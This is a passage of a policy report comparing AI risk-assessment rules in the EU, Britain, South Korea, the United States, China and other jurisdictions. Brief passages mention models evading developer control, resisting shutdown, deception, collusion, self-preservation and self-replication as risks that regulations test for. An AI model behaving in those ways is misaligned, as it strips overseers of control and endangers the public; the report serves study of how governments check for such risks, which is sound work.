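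Another difficulty is that the duty to assess systemic risk already applied in July 2026, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August. No decision has yet settled whether it can penalise earlier conduct. A fine would be less open to legal challenge if it were for a failure that continued after 2 August or for a misleading answer to one of the autumn requests.

The location of the victims also matters, because the Commission's power to evaluate a model for systemic risk concerns risks at Union level, and Hugging Face is American. This may be why the Commission keeps asking whether the incidents affected organisations in Europe. But an attack on an American company is good evidence of what the model could do to a European one. If the Commission had to wait for a European victim, the duty to assess risks in advance would lose much of its purpose.

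### No evaluation, order or fine so far

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the companies' answers. As of 6 December, there was no public record that the Commission had evaluated a frontier model under Article 92, ordered a change under Article 93 or fined a provider under Article 101. The compliance dialogues are private, so they may have led to improvements that outsiders cannot see.

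### Who does the work

Published figures put the team responsible for frontier models at about 40 people. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Stan, writing on 28 July 2026, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Neither article explains the difference, which may come from counting on different dates or counting different groups of staff. It is too small to affect the argument about capacity.

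METR's review of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. At that rate, 40 people could run about 16 such reviews at a time, enough to cover the four compulsory risks at four companies, but nobody would be left to read Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. The AI Office as a whole also has new work under the Omnibus, because it now supervises many AI systems as well as models.

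Outside experts can help the Office. The scientific panel has 60 members, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing. The Commission also wants to use specialised AI safety firms, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). But the Commission has to compete with the companies it regulates for the same few experts.

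Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular number of staff. Legislators expanded the Office's responsibilities but left their funding to later budget negotiations.

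### Talk first or act sooner?

The Commission has good reasons to begin with dialogue. The Code leaves many terms open, including what makes a safety margin adequate, and companies can fix an honest misunderstanding faster in a meeting than in court. Officials also learn how frontier companies work, which they need to know to write sensible orders. Companies may become less willing to volunteer information if they expect a fine whenever they admit a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before it had the power to require it.

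Uuk reports on an open letter from Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA that calls on the EU to follow its requests with the other available measures where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Some members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed it. The signatories object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Dialogue is poorly suited to checking such claims because a company can sound cooperative while leaving out the most important result.

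Some critics worry more about what the Commission enforces than about how quickly it acts. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights and risks to society. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to avoid "niche concerns" and work closely with the Commission staff who regulate online platforms. The Commission has about 40 people working on frontier safety, so every investigation of a hacking incident leaves them less time for risks such as mass surveillance. Industry groups complain that the law already diverts money from engineers to lawyers.

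Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as it did when the Commission enforced its rules on digital markets. This risk gives the Commission a reason to prepare its first case carefully, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Commission is being cautious because of the evidence or because of politics.

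So far, the Commission's pace resembles its early enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Christoph recalls that it opened a formal case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, and later ones against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but they persuaded platforms to take the law seriously. If the Commission opens investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have done so four or five months after gaining its powers. That isn't slow for a regulator, but a frontier developer may replace its flagship model in that time.

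The strongest criticism of the Commission is that it has not yet publicly tested a model. It could evaluate Sol to investigate a systemic risk without first accusing OpenAI of breaking the law or settling whether the research exemption covers the July test. It would then have its own evidence, and could order stronger safeguards if the results were worrying enough. An evaluation would take up scarce staff time and might annoy the US government, but if the Commission only asked more questions, it would still be relying on the companies' own accounts.

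## Other risk assessment duties in Europe

Most European law on AI risk concerns products and services, where the assessor usually knows who will use the technology and for what. The AI Act requires assessments from companies that build high-risk systems and from some organisations that use them, but the EU has postponed both duties until December 2027 at the earliest. A separate law requires the largest online services, which now include ChatGPT, to assess their risks every year. Britain relies on agreements with developers, and the Council of Europe has written a treaty and an accompanying assessment method.

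### Building a high-risk system

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks. According to the European Commission's text of the article, the provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates these risks and those from foreseeable misuse, and later adds any that appear in data from the system's use. It must remove or reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give customers the information they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

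Before launch, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance. Suppose a company builds software to score loan applicants and decides that the share of reliable borrowers wrongly rejected may differ by at most two percentage points between women and men. It runs the software on the records of 5,000 women and 5,000 men who repaid their loans. The software rejects 400 of the women (8%) and 250 of the men (5%). It fails the test because the three-point gap exceeds the limit. With samples this large, chance would rarely shift the gap by more than one point.

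A frontier developer can't run a test like this for biological attacks, because there aren't thousands of past attacks on record. It has to imagine who might misuse the model and guess how often they would try. The loan company, by contrast, knows how its system will be used, whom it will affect and what counts as a mistake.

The loan test is still limited, because the records cover only people who received a loan, and nobody knows whether the people the bank turned away would have repaid. If the bank used to reject almost everyone from one district, the company can learn little about how fairly its software treats applicants from that district.

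Article 9 also covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A bank might use software built for mortgages to assess student loan applications, or tell its staff never to overrule a score. The provider can warn against both but can't prevent them. As under the Code for frontier models, the provider is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

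### Using a high-risk system

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what it must contain:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own work
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
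- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. These deployers must assess nearly every type of system on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The law firm Freshfields explains that the exception is for safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity. Lenders that use AI to score people's credit and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must also carry out the assessment.

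Article 27 does not cover most private employers. A retailer that uses software to rank job applications does not have to assess the software's effect on applicants' rights, although the Act classifies this use as high-risk. The software's provider will have assessed the product, but it may know nothing about the retailer's applicants or how closely managers follow the rankings.

Article 27 is also weaker than Article 9 because it sets no level of risk at which a deployer must give up the system. The deployer has to describe the risks and its plans for dealing with them, and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems already on the market. It doesn't need that body's approval before using the system. A deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. This saves a small school from repeating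 work, but it could let the school copy an assessment that overlooks its own pupils.

The AI Office published a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the template, and its questions follow the structure of Article 27. An accompanying notice covers who must do an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the template on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

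Listing the affected rights is easier than deciding how badly a system affects them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers EU-funded researchers a method for doing this, though it is not official guidance. Assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or an average across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Averaging would be a mistake because a good rating for privacy could hide serious discrimination. But two assessors may still place the same harm on different levels, as with the verbal ratings that frontier developers use.

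Separate assessments can also miss a problem that many organisations share. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that if a leading language model is biased, its errors can spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. A bank whose software wrongly rejects 3% of good applicants may reasonably call that acceptable. But if every bank uses the same model and it rejects the same 3%, those people can't borrow from any bank, and no bank would see this in its own assessment.

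### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The AI Omnibus of July 2026 delayed the rules for systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Technical standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities were all delayed. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cite these delays as the reason for the later date, and argue that keeping the old one would have raised companies' costs too much.

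Without a harmonised standard, a provider gets no presumption of conformity and has to work out what an adequate test or an acceptable risk is. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still in development, so providers had no finished standard for the risk management that Article 9 requires.

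The Commission, too, missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. It had produced a draft by August.

By 2 August 2025, each member state was supposed to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that inspect certain systems before sale. In March 2026, Marcelin found that only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had named both authorities by 17 June, 12 had made some progress and six had named none. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. Once named, an authority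 also needs staff who can examine an AI system.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU gave itself more time without fixing the law. She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". People who want stronger protection have a different reason to object to the delay. Until December 2027, someone wrongly refused a loan by a scoring system can still rely on anti-discrimination and data protection laws, but the AI Act won't require anyone to look for such errors beforehand.

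The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early. The law firm Cooley explains that if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that sold its loan software to one bank in November 2027 could sell it unchanged to fifty more in 2028. A significant redesign would end the exemption, so the company might put off improvements that would make the software fairer.

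The Omnibus did make some substantive changes. It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into the EU's machinery law, where equivalent safety requirements are to apply by August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so features that only make a product more convenient generally won't count. It lets the Commission relax some of the Act's requirements, including Article 9, where another product law already gives equal protection.

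A delay was defensible while providers had no standards and many countries had no supervisor. But the European Parliament and Council used only a non-binding recital to call on the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies will have the same argument for another postponement. The frontier rules avoided this problem because one authority enforces them and the Code could be used in place of formal standards, even though methods for testing frontier models are less mature than those for testing loan software.

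### Yearly assessments by the largest online services

Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has required risk assessments from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, whatever technology the services use. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the law lists four groups of systemic risks: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. It doesn't define systemic risk itself.

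Under Article 34, a company must assess these risks at least once a year, and again before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds. Under Article 37, it must pay for an independent audit each year, and it must later publish reports on the assessment and the audit. The Code for frontier models requires outside testing in many cases but no comparable yearly audit.

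#### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

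OpenAI already has to assess its most capable models under Article 55 of the AI Act. The new duty covers many harms that a frontier assessment can leave out because they don't depend on the most advanced capabilities. For example, OpenAI will have to consider how ChatGPT affects teenagers' mental health, and whether its choice of sources distorts an election or deprives news sites of readers. It will also have to account for its advertising system and publish an archive of the advertisements.

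Vetted outside researchers also gain the right to request internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's measures work, and others can collect what is publicly accessible on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A frontier developer's public summary under the Code gives researchers much less information.

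It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The Commission designated the service as a search engine, but most conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which the law also covers. This reading makes sense because a teenager who asks for advice about self-harm faces much the same danger whether or not the model searches the web. If OpenAI could exclude ordinary chat, its assessment would leave out the way most people use the product.

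The two laws are awkward to enforce together. The Omnibus makes the Digital Services Act assessment the first point of entry for examining an AI system that is a very large search engine or is built into one. Commission staff handling that assessment may ask the AI Office for its opinion. But under the same recital, officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. If officials learned from confidential documents about ChatGPT that a safeguard was failing, the AI Office might have to ask OpenAI for the evidence again.

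#### What platforms' experience suggests

The platforms' record since 2023 gives some idea of what compulsory self-assessment can achieve. The Commission issued its first fine only in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission did not have to prove that X had misjudged a systemic risk to establish any of these breaches.

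A regulator can check fairly easily whether an archive works, but would find it much harder to show that a company should have rated a risk as high instead of medium. Several critics reviewed by Hacker and colleagues trace this difficulty to the law's open-ended list of risks, which leaves room for political pressure and lets platforms negotiate over what counts. One group describes a "convergence problem" in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can model the same risk in incompatible but legitimate ways, and neither the platform nor the regulator has a principled way to choose between them. Others warn that the AI Act's systemic risk duties could likewise create an appearance of control.

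Years of compulsory risk assessment at X did not prevent a foreseeable harm. Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, produced non-consensual intimate images on a large scale. In January 2026, after the damage was done, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. A duty to assess before launch evidently doesn't stop a company from launching something dangerous. The episode doesn't prove that assessments are useless, however, since nobody can count the harms that other platforms avoided.

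Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They object to the AI Act tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, because manipulation, discrimination and false information can spread through weaker ones. They are right that a threshold based on the number of users is a better way to find those harms. But it would be a poor way to find a model that could help build a biological weapon, because a single user might be enough to cause that harm. The EU therefore has good reason to keep both criteria, but it needs to let its officials share what they learn.

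### Britain's voluntary testing

No British statute requires developers to submit frontier models for testing. The government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, and said at the time that the institute would not be a regulator. It tests models by agreement with their developers and can't fine a company or block a release. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, oversee the use of AI in their own fields.

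In its first months, the institute struggled to get the access that companies had promised at Bletchley. It has since become one of the most capable public testers in the world. It tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, while the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to the model in May 2026. Companies may find it easier to share an unreleased model with a skilled partner that has no power to punish them. The institute can also disagree with them publicly, as it did with Anthropic over why newer Claude models behaved better in its tests.

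The weakness is that developers decide which models to share, how early and with what access. A company that expects a bad result can decline, and the companies that most need checking are probably not the ones most willing to cooperate. Good relations with developers also don't guarantee a safe test, as the institute's own incident in July 2026 showed.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not include an AI bill in that session's programme. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would create an AI authority, but such bills rarely become law without government support. A modest statute could keep the institute's testing role and require developers to give it access before release, so that they would no longer gain an advantage by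 avoiding testing.

### The Council of Europe's treaty and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Signing does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

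Article 16 requires each party to have the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law identified, assessed and reduced. This work must continue throughout a system's life and take account of how likely and severe the harm is. Where appropriate, it should include testing the system before first use and considering the views of the people affected. Governments must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

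The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other means, which gives governments wide discretion in how they regulate frontier developers. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security. The parties report to one another on what they have done, but no court or agency can fine a company under the convention.

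HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for doing such an assessment. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024, and governments may use it, adapt it or choose another method. Suppose a city wants software to select families for welfare fraud checks. It would first study the context, including whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. It would then consult the people the software might affect, such as claimants and caseworkers, and rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. A family that wrongly loses its income for a month may lose its home, and a later refund would not undo that harm. Finally, the city would draw up a plan to reduce the risks, and it would repeat the assessment as the software or its use changed.

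Two of these steps would strengthen Article 27, under which a deployer can complete its assessment without speaking to anyone the system affects or considering whether it should use AI in the first place. A city inside the EU could add both voluntarily when it fills in the Commission's template. They would take time and might end the project, so a city that has already bought the software has little reason to add them unless its government requires it.

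## Adoption in the United States, Asia and elsewhere

Outside the European Union, governments recommend risk assessment for advanced AI far more often than they require it. South Korea and a few US states have imposed legal duties on frontier developers. China requires companies to test public AI services before launch, but mainly for banned content. Most other countries have only guidance, strategies and bills that haven't passed.

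### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It covers jurisdictions that matter to the AI market or its regulation but have no frontier developer of their own, which excludes the United States and China. The twenty are the EU and nineteen others, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Kenya and Peru. France and Canada qualify because the estimated training compute of Mistral's and Cohere's models is below 10^26 operations.

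From 8 June to 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere. They accepted only original texts. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, or if its rules responded to a risk specific to such models. Rules on loss of control or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counted automatically. The researchers left out defence, national security and companies' voluntary commitments.

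They then recorded each relevant section of a document as one provision, noting who had to do what and what happened if they didn't. The provisions covered four subjects: assessing systemic risk, testing and verification, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded an absence. Claude models proposed the coding for most records, a researcher checked every field against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The final dataset had 382 provisions from 101 documents, along with 205 absences.

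Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are binding. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, though two of them, France and Germany, are bound by EU law.

These figures are a better measure of how many rules exist than of how strict they are. One sentence in a national strategy can count as much as Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Legal status can also be misleading. Japan has no binding provisions in the dataset, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. The 22% figure therefore understates the pressure on some companies. However, informal pressure gives a country little influence over a foreign developer that does not need its licence or sell to its government.

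#### Who assesses, and who sees the result

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing systemic risk. Of these provisions, 46% assign the duty to a public authority rather than a company. The UK government, for instance, has given itself ten such tasks.

Fewer than a quarter of the assessment provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority. A government body that carries out its own assessment has nobody to report to, but when a company assesses its own product without this requirement, the regulator may not learn of a danger in time to act on it.

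Only the EU and South Korea have binding rules in force that require AI providers across the economy to assess risks. Brazil's binding rules cover courts that use AI and people who distribute synthetic campaign material, while Australia's cover suppliers of internet services. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require providers to assess their systems, but none has passed. Chile's has been before the legislature since 2024, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

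Eleven jurisdictions have an AI testing body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Self-assessment is the usual method, appearing in 90 of the 136 provisions on testing and verification. Most of these provisions name a type of test but don't define a passing result. Human uplift studies appear in only two documents, the EU's Code of Practice and a British paper on evaluation methods.

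The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to use an assessment framework that contains some of the most specific questions about loss of control. These cover whether a system can be shut down without resisting, and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. But the framework applies to agencies as users of AI, and they may be poorly placed to answer these questions about a model that an outside company trained.

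### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the law's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, though the EU's duties had applied since August 2025. The law also covers foreign companies whose AI activities affect South Korea's market or users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

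South Korea's AI Basic Act has separate rules for "high-performance" AI, defined partly by training computation, and "high-impact" AI, defined by use. One system can fall under both, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

#### High-performance AI

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act contains the duty closest to the EU's. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act itself doesn't list particular dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control, and leaves the methods to the ministry.

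A system has to meet three conditions before the duty applies, as set out by Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could have a broad and significant effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The third condition is somewhat circular, because someone has to judge a system's risk to determine whether the law requires a risk assessment. In the EU, a model above the computation threshold is covered unless its provider can persuade the Commission otherwise. A developer in Korea, by contrast, could argue from the start that its system doesn't meet the third condition.

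Korea's computation threshold is ten times the EU's. Park writes that no Korean model reaches it and that probably only a few American ones do. The threshold spares Korean companies a burden, but it also exempts most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Article 30 of the Korean Act requires companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI verified and certified before they offer it. This wording probably explains an apparent contradiction in what Schwab and colleagues write about Korea. In their abstract, they write that outside the EU "no jurisdiction imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer", but in their findings on testing, they name Article 30 as one of two binding provisions that reach developers. The article counts as binding in the dataset because it is part of a statute, but a duty to make an effort is very hard to enforce. Park leaves it out when listing the obligations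 the Act places on companies.

The abstract is therefore the better guide to what testing Korea can enforce. Article 32 creates a binding duty to assess risk, and a developer could hardly assess a frontier model without testing it. But the article itself doesn't require any particular test, whereas Article 55 of the EU Act expressly requires model evaluation and adversarial testing.

#### High-impact AI

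The second set of rules covers AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans and student assessment among these fields. A company must check whether its product qualifies and can ask the ministry to confirm. If the product qualifies, the company needs a risk management plan, human oversight, measures to protect users, and records of what it has done. It must also be able to explain the system's results as far as technically feasible.

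Before putting high-impact AI into a product, companies must also "make efforts" to assess its effect on fundamental rights, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The ministry can't punish a company that skips this assessment. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must prioritize products that have been assessed.

The ministry has narrowed these rules through its guidelines. It noted that, apart from highly automated vehicles, few current uses count as high-impact. Park also objects that most of the duties protect the wrong people. If a company buys software to screen job applicants, the ministry's interpretation treats the company as the "user" whom the developer must protect, and the applicants as merely affected by the software. Only the rights assessment concerns the applicants, and companies can skip it without penalty. A presidential council has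 called for amendments to the Act to correct such flaws.

#### Enforcement

The ministry can order a company to correct a problem or suspend its activity, and can impose fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU's maximum fine for a general-purpose model is at least €15 million. A suspension order could cost a large developer far more than the fine, but a fine this small would do little to deter a company from defying the order.

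For now, the ministry rarely uses even these powers. The US International Trade Administration reports a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines unless there is serious harm, such as a death or human rights violations. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the privacy association IAPP, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

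A grace period is reasonable for small companies still learning what the rules mean. It makes less sense for Article 32, which applies to a few very large developers, most of which already do similar work for the EU. Korea could ask them for the same evidence with little extra work on their part. The Act already entitles the ministry to the results, which is more than most other jurisdictions in the survey can demand.

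### The United States

American law matters most to frontier AI because most of the leading developers are based in the United States. The states have gone further than the federal government. The Trump administration tried to use a 2025 bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, was the first state law aimed at frontier developers. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what thresholds they use, how they decide on safeguards and how they involve outside evaluators.

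The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading its developer's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This definition is narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk, which can include harm to fundamental rights and society, and more precise because it sets numerical thresholds.

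When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

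The summaries give the public more information than the EU's Code guarantees, but California's officials see less than the AI Office does because they don't automatically receive the full test results or the detailed reasons for accepting the risk. The law also has gaps in incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and others, which found that SB 53 does not require reports of near misses and provides no way to combine small incidents that point to the same problem.

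New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, it largely follows California's model. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

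California and New York both considered stronger rules than they adopted. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but later amendments removed it. Both states require a developer to describe how it judges risk, but neither sets a level of risk at which the developer must hold a model back. A developer could publish an honest report of a worrying result and release the model anyway, provided it had followed its own framework.

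#### Federal measures

President Trump scrapped his predecessor's AI policy at the start of his second term, but his administration has since moved towards some oversight. An executive order required it to produce a voluntary framework for testing advanced models by 1 August 2026. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reported that, before that deadline, officials were considering a joint proposal from OpenAI and Anthropic to cover all highly capable models, including open-source ones. Wide coverage would help keep competition fair, but developers can still decline to take part in a voluntary scheme.

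The government has stronger powers it can use case by case, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's Fable 5. Export controls let officials act quickly, but developers can't learn from them in advance what evidence would make a release acceptable. That guidance is the main thing a risk assessment law could add.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

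| Proposal | What sets it apart | Would release depend on an assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Only if the government steps in to block a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Yes, in every case it covers |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models | Only if the government steps in to block a model |

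The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to nuclear licensing, because a developer would have to wait for a decision. Under the other two, the government would have to find the danger in time. The SAFE AI Act could prove nearly as strict in practice, because evaluators working inside companies would make the danger easier to find. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear before then.

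All three would need more skilled staff than the government can easily keep. Chris Canal, who runs a testing company and has worked with the EU and British governments, told Axios that British officials had left at short notice for jobs at OpenAI several times. A regulator with too few testers would probably delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones based on the developer's assurances.

### China's tests before launch

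China has no general AI law. Park considers one unlikely and describes the country's approach as a series of rules for particular applications, especially generative AI and deepfakes. The generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that uses a model only for its own research is exempt.

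A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, sets out what the assessment involves, and a national standard based on it followed in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company checks both its training data and the model's answers:

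- Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions covering the 31 risks, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer, including ones about politics, religion and history.

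The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The pass marks are also unusually clear. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a review of more than 40 regulatory documents from several regions, found that companies generally get too little practical guidance on how to carry out risk assessments.

China ties the launch of a public AI service to a test result more firmly than the EU, Korea or California does. But the tests mostly cover content the government doesn't want people to read, along with some ordinary consumer harms. A 90% pass mark also suits such content better than catastrophic risks, because a company can later correct a model that gives one biased answer in ten, while one usable set of instructions for a nerve agent could be enough for an attack. The 2024 document mentions dangers such as self-replication and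 help with biological weapons only as long-term concerns and sets no test for them.

China's existing standard does not require tests for severe risks before launch, which helps to explain why Chinese companies can satisfy their regulator and still get failing grades for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute. China has the administrative machinery to require these tests, and could add them to the standard without passing a new law. The standard would still not cover research models that a company never offers to the public.

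### Should other countries regulate deployment instead?

Most countries will never host a frontier developer. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that these countries should stop trying to control how American and Chinese companies develop models. If an assessment duty becomes truly burdensome, he expects developers to enlist the US government, which can threaten retaliation. He argues that technology laws with effects abroad worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and that AI is now too prominent for that. He also doubts that the EU's rules add enough transparency beyond what SB 53 provides to have been worth the effort.

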